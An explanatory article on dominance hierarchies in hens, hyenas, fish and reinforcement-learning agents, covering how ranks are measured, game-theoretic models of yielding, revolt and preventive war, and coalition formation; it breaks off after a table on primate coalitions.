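# Dominance Hierarchies Among Learning Agents and How Stable They Are

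## What a dominance hierarchy is and how it is measured

A dominance hierarchy, or pecking order, is a lasting pattern in a group of animals in which, for each pair of members, one claims food, space or a mate and the other gives way. Biologists have found hierarchies in most of the animal societies they have studied, from insects to primates, and computer scientists have more recently seen them form among programs that learn by trial and error. A hierarchy can prevent a good deal of fighting, but only while it lasts, and low-ranking members may benefit from breaking it. How stable a hierarchy appears depends partly on what counts as a change.

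### Schjelderup-Ebbe's hens

The Norwegian zoologist Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe was ten when he started recording which hen pecked which, according to *The centennial of the pecking order* (Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022). The hens often pecked one another when they competed for food, but not at random. Some could peck every other hen in the yard, and some took pecks from all the rest. *Universality out of order* (Holme, 2022) dates Schjelderup-Ebbe's first paper on the subject to 1913, when he was 19. A dissertation followed in 1921 and his best-known account in 1922.

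Two hens seemed to settle which was dominant when they first met, and the result then stood unless some rare incident reversed it. Schjelderup-Ebbe thought "momentary courage or luck" often decided the winner, which was not necessarily the stronger, bigger or older bird.

He also proposed that the order regulates conflict within the group. Strauss and Shizuka (2022) draw a testable prediction from this in *The dynamics of dominance*. If he was right, disturbing the order should increase conflict and the harm it causes. If disturbances often do little harm, it is harder to argue that stable hierarchies arose because they keep the peace. The order could regulate conflict without any hen aiming at peace. Eli Strauss, who studies spotted hyenas, calls the view of dominant animals as benevolent leaders "wishful thinking" in the University of Cincinnati's *Unlocking the mysteries of the pecking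 order*, and says that high-ranking animals use their status for themselves.

Masure and Allee (1934), in *The Social Order in Flocks of the Common Chicken and the Pigeon*, repeated the observations in Chicago. They watched 13 young hens for 60 days, worked out who pecked whom in every pair, and saw no reversals. The order was less stable among 11 young cocks of the same breed in the same building. After 70 days, two of their relationships were still unsettled and four others had reversed once each. The cocks kept fighting even when the record made the likely winner fairly clear.

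### Relationships, ranks and cycles

Most biologists now use a definition by Carlos Drews, which Strauss and colleagues treat as the foundation of the field. Drews defines dominance as a pattern in repeated contests between two individuals, where the same one consistently wins and the other yields by default instead of escalating. The winner is dominant and the loser subordinate only within that pair, so a hen can be dominant towards one neighbour and subordinate to another.

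Suppose an observer watches four hens, A, B, C and D, and counts 43 contests. In the table, each row shows one hen's wins, and the columns show which hens she beat.

| Winner | over A | over B | over C | over D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| B | 1 | – | 8 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 2 | – | 4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

If an arrow runs from the dominant to the subordinate in each pair, the table becomes this diagram:

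```
A --> B --> C --> D
A --------> C
A --------------> D
      B --------> D
```

The six arrows together are the dominance hierarchy. A hen's rank is her position in it. A dominates three others and ranks first, B dominates two, C one and D none. The order is linear, or transitive, because it contains no cycles. If C dominated A instead, A would still dominate B and B would still dominate C, forming a cycle. Each of the three would then dominate two hens, and the data would give no basis for ranking one above another, even though every pair has a clear relationship. Schjelderup-Ebbe reported such cycles, and Masure and Allee found one among their 13 hens and six among the cocks.

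A small group can easily form a linear hierarchy by chance, so linearity there is weak evidence of any other cause. If a coin toss decided each of the six relationships among four hens, 24 of the 64 possible outcomes, or 38 percent, would be linear. With six animals, the figure drops to about 2 percent. Strauss and colleagues conclude that hierarchies across many species contain fewer cycles than chance would produce.

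An arrow also doesn't show how one-sided a relationship is. A beat D every time, while C won two of her ten contests with B. Masure and Allee found that pecking between their pigeons usually went both ways, and that a bird could chase another at the start of an hour and flee from it before the end. They called this lopsided but two-way pattern "peck-dominance", to distinguish it from the hens' "peck-right", where one bird does all the pecking. A revolt is a subordinate's attempt to reverse the relationship by no longer yielding. Because a subordinate pigeon can win now and then without revolting, an observer can't tell from a single upset whether a revolt has begun.

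The right way to measure dominance is to count contests rather than what the winners gain from them. In the middle of the twentieth century, some primatologists used access to food or mates as a stand-in for dominance, and ran into difficulty because these measures correlated poorly with aggression. Likewise, a software agent that collects the most reward has not necessarily made any other agent yield.

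### Inferring ranks from contests

With a full table like the one above, anyone can read off the order. Field records are rarely full, and researchers rely on algorithms.

One family of methods reorders the rows and columns of the table. *Social Inequality and Its Dynamics in Spotted Hyenas* (Strauss, 2019) describes the most common version, which looks for the order with the fewest inconsistencies, meaning pairs in which the lower-ranked animal won most of the contests. It breaks ties by choosing the order whose inconsistencies span the smallest differences in rank. The order A, B, C, D has no inconsistencies. In the version with a cycle, every possible order has at least one, and three orders tie for best.

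Elo rating, which comes from chess, updates each animal's score after every contest. The winner gains, and the loser loses, k(1 − p) points, where p is the probability of that win, estimated from the two scores beforehand, and k is a constant that the researcher picks. An upset moves the scores more than an expected win does. *Female gorillas form highly stable dominance relationships* used common settings, a starting score of 1,000 and k = 100. If A and B start level and A wins, she rises to 1,050 and B falls to 950. A's chance of winning the next contest is now about 64 percent. If B wins it, she gains 64 points and passes A, 1,014 to 986. With k = 20, the same upset would have cut a 100-point gap to about 74 points and left A ahead. How volatile a hierarchy looks on an Elo chart therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of k. If k is very small, the scores may fail to follow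 changes that really happened (Methods Blog, 2018).

Sparse data make the problem worse by making a hierarchy look less stable than it is. Suppose C has a steady 20 percent chance of beating B, and an observer ranks the hens afresh each year. If the observer sees only one contest between them per year, the rankings from two successive years will disagree 32 percent of the time. Each disagreement will look like a rank reversal, even though C's chance of winning has not changed. With nine contests a year, the rankings will disagree about 4 percent of the time.

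Strauss tested this by simulating groups of about 20 animals over 20 periods, so that he knew the true order, and hiding the contests of roughly 20, 50 or 80 percent of the pairs. The more pairs he hid, the more reversals all six of his ranking methods reported. When the true order was fairly stable, every method overestimated the amount of change. The methods that started from the previous period's order and revised it only where new contests required it did better. In 27 years of records on female hyenas, about two thirds of the pairs had no recorded contest in an average year. The orders that matrix reordering computed from scratch each year predicted the next year's winners poorly.

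A method that carries the old order forward also builds some persistence into the results, and in Strauss's most turbulent simulations the most conservative method missed real changes. The number of changes detected also depends on how often the animals are observed. Strauss and Shizuka note that monthly checks over a year can detect at most 11 changes in an animal's position, while daily checks can detect 364. A count of rank changes therefore reveals little about how stable a group is unless it is reported with the sampling effort and the ranking method.

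### Prestige, leadership and assigned power

A table of contests measures only one of several kinds of influence. The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White distinguished dominance, which rests on threat or fear, from prestige, which people freely grant to someone skilled or knowledgeable because they hope to learn from that person. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* adopts this distinction and their argument that prestige is unique to humans. The distinction matters for stability because people who defer to an expert do so by choice and can stop without having to revolt.

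Leadership is also different from dominance. *How to Get the Biggest Slice of the Cake* defines it as a more than random influence on what the group does. Hen D could lead the flock to water every morning and still lose every contest at the trough. Biologists use the term leverage for control over something that nobody can take by force, which can give a weak animal some power over a strong one.

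A chain of command is a ranking that someone has written down. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the examples of corporations and armies, with their titles and insignia. They also cite experiments in which designers imposed a similar structure on artificial agents. In one, the designers fixed a network of dominance-like relationships in advance. In another, an agent's position determined which actions it could take. Rachum and colleagues instead gave their agents no ranks and looked at whether any would emerge.

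I would not treat these designs as interchangeable, and neither should a reader who wants to know whether hierarchies last.

When a hierarchy has emerged among the agents, its persistence needs an explanation, because each subordinate could press its claim at any moment but keeps yielding. If the rules of an experiment stop a low-placed agent from refusing, its obedience reflects the rules and no revolt is possible.

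### Kinds of instability

Biologists have used "instability" to mean several things, and Strauss and Shizuka propose separate names for them. Membership instability is a change in who belongs to the group, as when D dies or a stranger, E, arrives. Rank instability is a change in the order of the animals, as when B starts to beat A regularly and takes first place. Aggression network instability is a loss of order in the contests themselves, seen in new cycles or in pairs whose results have become inconsistent. Some researchers object that cycles can be lasting, so counting them is an imperfect way to measure this kind of instability.

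A lost fight, an injury and an absence can each occur without the others, but they often come together. The second-ranking cock in Masure and Allee's flock hurt an eye in a fight, and Masure and Allee removed him for two weeks. He had healed when he came back, but he now ranked last. Even the cock that had been at the bottom, which they had never seen peck another, pecked him. They could not tell whether the lost fight, the injury or the absence had lowered his rank.

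Strauss and Shizuka also separate active from passive changes of rank. An active change reverses an existing relationship, while a passive change comes from births, deaths and movements between groups, without any reversal. If A dies, B becomes first without having beaten anyone new. Active and passive changes can cancel out. If C overtakes B in the same season that E arrives and dominates everyone, the order becomes E, A, C, B, D. C has moved up one place by active change and down one by passive change, so it is still third, and comparing only its rank before and after would miss the reversal.

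Passive changes in rank affect what an animal gains by challenging another. Where subordinates tend to rise by outliving those above them, waiting is a reasonable strategy and a risky fight is less attractive. Female spotted hyenas tend to fall instead, because a young female normally takes the rank just below her mother and pushes down the females beneath. *Demographic turnover can be a leading driver of hierarchy dynamics* concludes that births and deaths are likely to erode whatever a hyena gains by active competition, unless she reaches the very top.

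"Stable" is also ambiguous because a hierarchy can stay linear while the animals in it change places. If A and B trade places, the order among the four hens is still linear. Studies of small groups of chickens, mice and cichlid fish found that when relationships shifted, the group tended to move from one cycle-free order to another, which Strauss and Shizuka describe as "dynamic stability".

### The game of Chicken and agents that learn

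Game theorists model this kind of contest as the game of Chicken, also called Hawk-Dove. Each of two players chooses to press or yield without knowing the other's choice. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | Other yields | Other presses |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | R, R | S, T |
| **Press** | T, S | P, P |

The payoffs satisfy T > R > S > P. A player gets T for pressing when the other yields, R when both yield, S for yielding when the other presses, and P when both press. Yielding is therefore better if the other player presses (S > P), and pressing is better if the other yields (T > R). This gives the game two Nash equilibria in which neither player randomises. In each, one player presses, the other yields, and neither can gain by changing only its own choice. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which it presses, but because both have the same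 payoffs, the payoffs do not determine which equilibrium is played. Rachum and colleagues model a dominance relationship as a pair's tendency to keep playing one of these two equilibria.

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error. In each round it receives an observation, such as the identity of its opponent, and picks an action according to its policy, a rule that gives every action a probability for every observation. It then receives a reward, a number that the designer has assigned to the outcome. After a batch of rounds, the learning algorithm makes actions that brought more reward than usual more likely and the rest less likely. It changes the probabilities in small steps because one good result may be luck. The agent also has to try actions that look inferior occasionally, or it would never discover that one of them had become worthwhile. If actions have delayed effects,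 the algorithm also counts later rewards, usually giving them less weight.

Against an opponent with fixed habits this is a well-defined problem. Let q be the probability that the opponent presses. Pressing then earns qP + (1 − q)T on average and yielding earns qS + (1 − q)R, so pressing pays more only when

q < (T − R) / [(T − R) + (S − P)].

Given enough rounds, the agent should learn to press against opponents below this threshold and to yield to those above it.

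When both players learn, q is no longer fixed. Suppose two agents start near the threshold and one happens to press a little more often for a while. The other now does better by yielding, so it yields more often. This makes pressing more rewarding for the first agent, which then presses even more, and a chance difference in early play can become a fixed relationship. Mutual learning does not always settle, however. The standard guarantees for a single learner don't apply, because they assume an environment that always responds in the same way, and in some games the agents keep adjusting to each other indefinitely. Even when a pair does settle, each agent has learned only what works against the partner it trained with.

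To form a full pecking order, agents also need to tell their opponents apart, or at least see some cue to rank. Hen B has to yield to A but act aggressively toward C, and an agent that observes the same thing in both cases will follow the same policy against both. Hens are good at telling each other apart, and Stanford University's *Dominance Hierarchies* mentions one that could recognise 27 others.

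Rachum and colleagues measure dominance between two learners by comparing the share of their meetings in which each one presses. Agent i counts as dominant over agent j if i's share exceeds j's by more than a set threshold, which is 0.55 in their experiments. An agent that presses in 90 percent of its meetings with a partner that presses in 15 percent is therefore dominant. If two agents take turns pressing, each presses half the time, so the difference is zero and neither is dominant. The difference is also zero if both press at random half the time. How often both agents press at once distinguishes the two cases, since this happens in a quarter of meetings when they press at random and never when they take turns.

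## Game theory of yielding without a fight

If an animal's opponent is certain to press its claim, pressing back means a fight, which can easily do the animal more harm than the food or mate is worth. Yielding is then the better choice for the animal itself, so an animal that yields need not be timid.

The ethologist Konrad Lorenz thought that animals limited their aggression to avoid endangering their species' survival. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) used game theory and computer simulation to argue that "limited war" also benefits the individual. They simulated five fixed rules for when to use dangerous tactics and concluded that the stable one was "retaliator", which displays harmlessly and turns dangerous only if the opponent does. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) accepted the correction that a mixture of hawks,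 which always attack, and bullies, which attack but run from anyone who fights back, could be stable in the same game.

Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, now give less weight to retaliation than to what the loser could still gain by surviving. Newly emerged honeybee queens, for example, fight to the death because at most one of them can inherit the colony, and a queen that retreats would have no later chance to do so.

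### Two players

Maynard Smith and Parker analysed the simpler Hawk-Dove game, in which winning a prize adds V to an animal's payoff and an injury reduces it by D. If both animals only display, each has an even chance of the prize and expects V/2. If one escalates and the other displays, the first takes V and the other gets nothing. If both escalate, each is equally likely to win the prize or suffer the injury, and expects (V − D)/2. When D is larger than V, the game is Chicken. When V is larger, escalating is better whatever the opponent does, so neither animal should yield.

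A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once almost everyone in a population uses it, no rare alternative does better. If the two animals cannot tell their positions apart and D exceeds V, the stable strategy is to escalate with probability V/D.

To illustrate what such a pair loses, we can use the payoffs T = 5, R = 0, S = −2 and P = −10, which Rachum and colleagues gave their learning agents. Nobody measured these numbers in animals.

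| | Other yields | Other presses |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 0, 0 | −2, 5 |
| **Press** | 5, −2 | −10, −10 |

Suppose that nothing has settled who presses. In the mixed equilibrium, each player presses with a probability q that leaves the other indifferent between its two actions:

5(1 − q) − 10q = −2q, so q = 5/13, or about 38 percent.

Each player then averages −2 × 5/13, or about −0.77 per meeting. Both press in about 15 percent of meetings, and the pair loses more in those clashes than it gains in all its other meetings.

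| Arrangement | Player 1 | Player 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsettled (mixed equilibrium) | −0.77 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Player 1 dominates | 5 | −2 | 1.5 |
| Strict turn-taking | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Both always yield | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both players yielding isn't an equilibrium, because either could switch to pressing and get 5. Turn-taking is an equilibrium, because a player that presses out of turn gets −10 instead of −2, and a player that yields on its turn to press gets 0 instead of 5. Turn-taking avoids fights as well as dominance does and earns the pair the same total.

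A pair may settle on dominance because of what the players can perceive and remember, since nothing in the payoffs explains it. Maintaining dominance only requires each player to recognise the other, while alternating requires both to keep track of whose turn it is or see a signal that indicates it. An agent that observes only its opponent's identity cannot take turns deliberately, however well it learns.

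### Orders that follow an arbitrary cue

Suppose both players can see who reached the food first, and arriving first is unrelated to strength or hunger. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that such a cue can still settle the contest. In a population where the first to arrive presses and the latecomer yields, each member arrives first half the time and averages 1.5 under the payoffs above. A newcomer that ignores the cue and always presses averages −2.5, because it fights whenever it arrives second. One that always yields averages −1, and one that keeps to the old mixed strategy averages −1.58.

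The opposite convention, in which latecomers press their claim and earlier arrivals yield, is equally stable. The payoffs rule out ignoring who arrived first, but they don't determine which convention the population adopts.

When arrival order is the cue, everybody gets the better role some of the time. A dominance hierarchy forms when the cue stays with the same individual. If hens with darker combs pressed and those with paler combs yielded, the paler hen in a pair would lose every time, even though comb color had nothing to do with strength. Memory of an earlier contest can have the same effect. Schjelderup-Ebbe thought that luck often decided the first contest between two hens. If both hens then expect the earlier winner to press, the winner does best by pressing and the loser does best by yielding.

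Maynard Smith and Parker wrote that dominance hierarchies and quarrels between territorial neighbours could not count as evidence for their theory, because an animal's behaviour in these cases probably depends on past meetings with the same opponent, which their theory left out.

A convention can make the stronger animal yield to the weaker one if fights are dangerous enough. Suppose the stronger animal wins three fights in four. Against a weaker opponent that is certain to escalate, it should still back down if the harm from an injury is more than three times the value of the prize, because its expected loss from fighting then exceeds its expected gain. Maynard Smith and Parker called such conventions "paradoxical" and doubted that they occur in nature. Whenever a paradoxical convention is stable, so is the "commonsense" one, in which the weaker animal yields, and evolution is more likely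 to reach the commonsense one. *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* finds that only the commonsense convention survives if animals occasionally fight when they should retreat.

The field evidence for purely arbitrary cues has weakened. Maynard Smith and Parker reported an experiment on swallowtail butterflies, whose males hold hilltops where females come to mate. The experimenter let two males occupy one hilltop on alternate days for two weeks, so each was in effect its owner. When he released both on the same day, they fought a long and damaging contest. That fits a rule that owners win, but each male may also have learned over the two weeks how valuable the hilltop was.

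Studies of speckled wood butterflies gave stronger grounds for the same doubt about ownership conventions. In an early experiment, a male that had just taken over a patch of sunlight always beat the previous owner, as an ownership convention would predict. Later observers found that previous owners usually won their patches back, and that a male persisted longer if he had recently met females nearby. Leimar and McNamara conclude that owners win mainly because they are better fighters or have more reason to persist.

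### A linear order of six

Place six agents in a linear hierarchy, let each meet the other five equally often, and keep the same illustrative payoffs. An agent that dominates k of its rivals gets 5 from each of those and −2 from each of the remaining 5 − k, an average of

[5k − 2(5 − k)] / 5 = (7k − 10) / 5.

| Rank | Rivals dominated | Average payoff | Compared with the unsettled −0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
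| 1 | 5 | 5.0 | +5.77 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.6 | +4.37 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.2 | +2.97 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.8 | +1.57 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.6 | +0.17 |
| 6 | 0 | −2.0 | −1.23 |

The group's average rises from −0.77 to 1.5. The fifth agent is barely better off than it was without any order, and the bottom agent is worse off but can't bring back the unsettled state alone. If it starts pressing against one rival that keeps pressing back, its average falls from −2 to −3.6.

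So an order can cut the group's losses and still leave its lowest member worse off than no order would. The lowest member is worse off in any game of Chicken, because a player's average in the mixed equilibrium lies between S and the larger payoff R, while an agent that everyone dominates gets S every time. The group's gain, however, depends on the payoffs. If two agents that both yielded got 4 each instead of nothing, the unsettled average would be about 3.3, and a hierarchy would lower it to 1.5.

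The total is the same for any complete set of dominance relationships, with or without cycles, because every pair contributes 5 − 2 = 3. A linear order divides that total most unequally. If three of the six agents dominated three rivals each and the other three dominated two each, all six would do better than in the unsettled state. Turn-taking in every pair would give everyone 1.5. All of these arrangements are equilibria, and the linear order has no advantage for the group over the others.

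### Assessed fighting ability

The rival explanation is that animals yield to opponents they judge to be stronger. On this view, ranks reflect fighting ability, and animals display, push and spar partly to find out who is the better fighter.

Maynard Smith and Parker worked through an example in which two rams butt heads over a prize worth 10 points. Losing the first round takes away 1 point, and each further loss takes away twice as many as the one before. If the stronger ram wins every round, the weaker can tell from one loss that it is weaker, and it leaves. If the stronger wins 70 to 80 percent of rounds, the stable strategy is to retreat after losing the third. If the rams are equal, a lost round gives them no information, and the stable population is a mixture in which 28 percent give up after losing the first round and 72 percent go on to the fourth.

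An animal can also appear stronger than it is, for instance by growing a mane. Maynard Smith and Parker found that bluffing spreads if opponents can't detect it without a real fight. Ranks based on assessment may therefore follow apparent strength.

Mesterton-Gibbons and Dugatkin (1995), in *Toward a theory of dominance hierarchies*, applied assessment to whole groups. Their animals differ in fighting ability, but the better fighter doesn't always win. The chance of a linear hierarchy falls as the group grows, but with assessment it stays appreciable for groups of up to seven or eight. Without assessment it drops almost to zero. Even with assessment, a hierarchy is unlikely to match fighting ability exactly unless the group is small. As a rough illustration, if the stronger animal in each pair has a 75 percent chance of dominating, independently of the other pairs, all three relationships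 in a group of three will match strength 42 percent of the time, while all 15 in a group of six will match about 1 percent of the time.

Hall, Porter and Dawkins (2020), in *Dominance, sharing, and assessment in an iterated Hawk–Dove game*, asked when a pair that meets repeatedly should settle into dominance at all. Their prize is worth 1, and two animals that both yield split it. Winning a fight costs 0.1, and they varied the cost of losing. They ran tournaments of 1,000-round contests among 16 strategies, and one strategy was evolutionarily stable at all three costs they tried. If both animals use it and know each other's strength, the outcome depends on how often the stronger would win a fight:

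| Cost of losing a fight | Share the prize | Keep fighting | Stronger dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | below 64% | 64–82% | above 82% |
| 0.6 | below 60% | never | above 60% |
| 1.2 | never | never | always |

Animals share only when they lose little by fighting and their opponents are similar to them. Animals that could learn each other's strength only by fighting did best if they fought for a limited period and then kept to the result. The more evenly matched they were, the longer they fought.

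These results support dominance over sharing across a wide range of conditions, but are weaker evidence that strength must decide who dominates. Hall and colleagues left ownership out of the model, and none of their strategies followed an arbitrary cue or a convention that the weaker animal presses and the stronger yields. Where fighting is most damaging in their model, the payoffs would allow the weaker animal to dominate in a single round, provided the stronger would win no more than about 57 percent of fights. Arbitrary orders are therefore most plausible among animals of similar strength.

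### If the group forms afresh

The two explanations differ in what should happen if the same animals forget one another and start again. If luck settled each relationship, the new order should be unrelated to the old one, and in a group of six, about half of the 15 relationships would match by chance. If fighting ability settled them, the old order should largely return.

"Largely" is a weaker prediction than it looks. If the stronger animal comes out on top in 75 percent of pairs each time the group forms, a relationship has a 62.5 percent chance of going the same way both times. That makes about nine matching relationships out of 15, against seven or eight by luck alone. Chance often produces a difference of two, so researchers would need many re-formed groups to tell the explanations apart.

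The return of the same hierarchy would not prove that strength mattered, because a convention based on comb colour would restore it just as reliably. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to change either the cue or the animals' strength while holding the other constant. Linearity is also ambiguous evidence. If a coin toss decided every pair, only about one group of eight in 6,700 would be linear, so frequent linear orders in groups of that size are evidence against chance deciding each pair separately. However, a convention in which the older animal presses and the younger yields would produce a perfectly linear order every time.

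### What the models take for granted

All these calculations treat the payoffs as known. The animals in Hall and colleagues' model don't know at first who is stronger, but they know the exact payoffs of winning and losing and how strength varies in the population. They update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which gives the revised probability after new evidence. Leimar and McNamara doubt that real animals can do this in a social group, where much of what an animal needs to predict is how its companions make decisions. They expect animals to use simpler rules that work reasonably well, such as learning from reward.

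The six-agent example also assumes that the agents recognize one another. If they can't, and each must treat all its rivals alike, the illustrative payoffs still allow an unequal equilibrium in which two agents always press and four always yield. The pressers average 2 and the yielders −0.8. But the two pressers fight every time they meet, and the four yielders have no ranking among themselves. The group averages only 0.13, compared with 1.5 when every pair has a settled relationship.

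Fights must also carry a large enough penalty to give subordinates a reason to yield. If the penalty for a clash in the example were 1 instead of 10, pressing would be the better reply even to an opponent that was certain to press.

An equilibrium calculation tests whether one agent would gain by changing its behaviour while the other agents' behaviour and every agent's strength stay the same. It doesn't show how a group forms a hierarchy or how long the hierarchy will last. If a subordinate grows stronger or finds an ally, the game changes and the earlier calculation no longer applies.

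## Game theory of revolt when strengths or alliances change

A subordinate should stop yielding when it can expect more from a fight and its aftermath than from yielding. If the subordinate in the earlier illustrative example grows stronger, it loses less in a fight, while the dominant still gets −10. F is the subordinate's new payoff from a fight. Each cell gives the subordinate's payoff, then the dominant's.

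| | Dominant yields | Dominant presses |
|---|---|---|
| **Subordinate yields** | 0, 0 | −2, 5 |
| **Subordinate presses** | 5, −2 | F, −10 |

While F is below −2, the old hierarchy remains an equilibrium, because a subordinate that expects the dominant to press still does best by yielding. Once F rises above −2, the subordinate does better by pressing whatever the dominant does, so the dominant's best reply is to yield and the relationship reverses. For example, the old hierarchy is still an equilibrium after F rises from −10 to −3, but not after a further rise to −1.

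The subordinate may become a much better fighter than the dominant before the order fails, as in the paradoxical conventions described earlier. Suppose the winner of a fight gets 5 and the loser gets −25, so two equal opponents each expect −10. The order then fails only when the subordinate's chance of winning passes about 77 percent. An order can therefore survive a large shift in strength and then break suddenly.

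The subordinate yields only if it thinks the dominant is likely enough to press. The probability it requires rises with F, so the hierarchy becomes more fragile as F increases.

| Subordinate's payoff from a fight | Dominant must press at least |
|---|---|
| −10 | 38% of the time |
| −6 | 56% |
| −4 | 71% |
| −3 | 83% |
| −2 | always |

At −3, a dominant that gives way in one meeting out of five has already lost its hold on any subordinate that notices.

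The reversal can happen without a fight if both sides know that the balance has changed. If the dominant agent doesn't know, it will keep making the same demands. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes a disagreement about relative strength before the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan could not settle the disagreement by announcing how good its army was, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it, and revealing its plans would have made them less likely to work.

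### Revolt as an investment

A subordinate that looks ahead may revolt before F reaches −2. Suppose, with the original payoffs, that it fights for n rounds, after which the dominant gives in for good with probability p. If the dominant holds out, the subordinate goes back to yielding. Each round of fighting costs the subordinate 8, the difference between −10 and −2. Each round after a success gains it 7, the difference between 5 and −2. Let d be the discount factor, so that a payoff one round later is worth d times as much as the same payoff now. The revolt pays if

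7p × dⁿ / (1 − d) > 8 × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d), or dⁿ > 8 / (8 + 7p).

The table gives the largest whole number of rounds for which this holds, as an illustration only.

| Discount factor | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8 rounds | 36 | 62 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

Whether revolt is worthwhile depends heavily on the subordinate's patience and strength. If its payoff from a fight has risen to −4, each round of revolt leaves it only 2 worse off. With d = 0.99, a revolt can then last up to 29 rounds at p = 0.1, or 100 at p = 0.5, and still be worthwhile, although the old order is still an equilibrium of the single-round game.

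The weak point of this calculation is p, because the payoffs don't determine who will give up first. Once a revolt has begun, the dominant also gets −10 if both fight on, −2 if it gives in, and 5 if the rebel gives up. Like the rebel, it could lose 8 or gain 7 by fighting on instead of giving in. A dominant with several subordinates may have an extra reason to hold out. Fearon points out that a state may fight a damaging war if a concession would lead others to think it unwilling to fight, and a dominant that gave in to one rebel could likewise encourage the rest to revolt.

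### Attacking before the balance shifts

A dominant agent that expects to weaken may do better to fight early, even though fighting destroys part of what the two sides are competing for and so some peaceful division should leave both better off. Fearon attributes this to a commitment problem, in which the rising side cannot bind itself to respect that division once it is stronger.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a version that can be illustrated with numbers. In this example, two very patient sides share a resource worth 1 per period. Either can fight for all of it, but a fight permanently destroys 20 percent of its value. The declining side has a 70 percent chance of winning now and a 40 percent chance from the next period on.

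- If it fights now, it expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 per period.
- If it waits, the rising side will be able to get 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 by fighting and will accept no less, which leaves at most 0.52.

The declining side therefore attacks. A permanent split of 0.58 to 0.42 would have been better for both, since the rising side expects only 0.24 from a fight now. But the rising side would reopen that bargain as soon as it could get 0.48. Had the declining side's chance of winning fallen only to 50 percent, waiting would have left it 0.60, and peace would have held. For very patient sides, the declining one attacks if

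s(1 − f) > f,

where s is the rise in the other side's chance of winning and f is the share that a fight destroys. With f at 20 percent, s must exceed 25 percentage points.

In this model, both sides agree about their relative strength. The declining side fights because, as Fearon puts it, it fears the peace it would otherwise have to accept, and it need not fear a later attack. German leaders risked war in 1914 partly because they expected Russia to grow stronger, though Fearon doubts that this motive alone caused the war.

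The threshold in F predicts that the subordinate escalates after it has grown strong, whereas the commitment problem predicts that the dominant attacks before then. In the second case, the rising subordinate has every reason to keep the peace while it grows. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that weak but rising states have started wars, citing Germany and Japan in the Second World War.

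Fearon adds that a rising side can sometimes avoid an attack by limiting its own strength. Some coral-dwelling fish seem to do this. They live in groups ranked by size, and according to *Resolving social conflict among females without overt aggression*, experiments show that the threat of eviction makes a subordinate stop growing before it gets too close in size to the fish above it. Evictions are extremely rare. *The role of threats in animal cooperation* points out that low-ranking fish might instead stay small because they get less food, so the size gaps alone do not show that the threat is responsible. Related species also behave differently. In *Pay-to-stay drives the evolution of helping independent of kin selection*, dominant anemonefish of one species punished subordinates only when they were close in size, while those of another punished subordinates whatever the size difference.

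Subordinates have reason to show restraint only if it keeps them safer. Dominant female banded mongooses evict subordinates that compete with them to breed, but the subordinates still breed. *Reproductive control via eviction (but not the threat of eviction)* gives two likely reasons. An evicted female that was pregnant could usually return to the group if she lost her litter, and dominants often evicted females that weren't pregnant.

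How far the theory of preventive war carries over to animals or programs depends on the assumptions behind it. Powell lists four:

1. Neither side can commit itself to future divisions.
2. Each can use force to lock in an expected share.
3. Force destroys some of what they are dividing.
4. The share each could lock in changes over time.

Animals easily meet most of these conditions, since they can't make binding contracts, they injure each other when they fight, and they grow and age. It is doubtful that they meet the second, because in the models the winner of a war decides the division permanently, whereas a beaten rival in an animal group may return to the food the next day. An early attack helps the dominant animal only if it kills, cripples or evicts the rival, or leaves the rival unwilling to fight again.

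The dominant player must also respond to a decline before it happens. Natural selection could produce such a response without conscious foresight, but a reinforcement learning agent could learn it only if it had experienced similar declines in training and could observe some cue that preceded them. In repeated Chicken, the agent also has no action that removes the other player. It can lock in an advantage only by changing what the other player learns. To do that deliberately, it needs opponent shaping, a form of learning that takes into account how an agent's actions affect the other player's learning.

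### Allies

Gaining an ally can push a subordinate past the threshold for revolt even if the subordinate's own strength stays the same. In *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*, Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose (2008) follow a classical model of combat and calculate a coalition's strength by multiplying its members' average strength by the square of their number. Two animals of strength 5 then count as 20 against a lone opponent of strength 10 and win two fights in three, whereas simply adding their strengths would give them an even chance. With a third ally of strength 5, the coalition wins 82 percent of fights. If a win is worth 5 to each ally and a loss −25, as in the earlier example, the average payoff per ally rises from −5 with two allies to about −0.5 with three, which is still a small loss.

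A coalition also has to be worth joining. In van Schaik, Pandit and Vogel (2004), *A model for within-group coalitionary aggression among males*, male primates compete for a fixed number of fertilisations, and each male's share is smaller than that of the male above him by a constant proportion b. The strength of a coalition is the sum of its members' shares. For a group of ten, leaving out the cost of forming a coalition, their formula gives these values:

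| b | Share of rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Can 2 and 3 beat 1? | Rank 3's gain from rising one place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15% | 14% | 12% | yes | 1.4 points |
| 0.3 | 31% | 22% | 15% | yes | 6.5 points |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 13% | no | 12.5 points |

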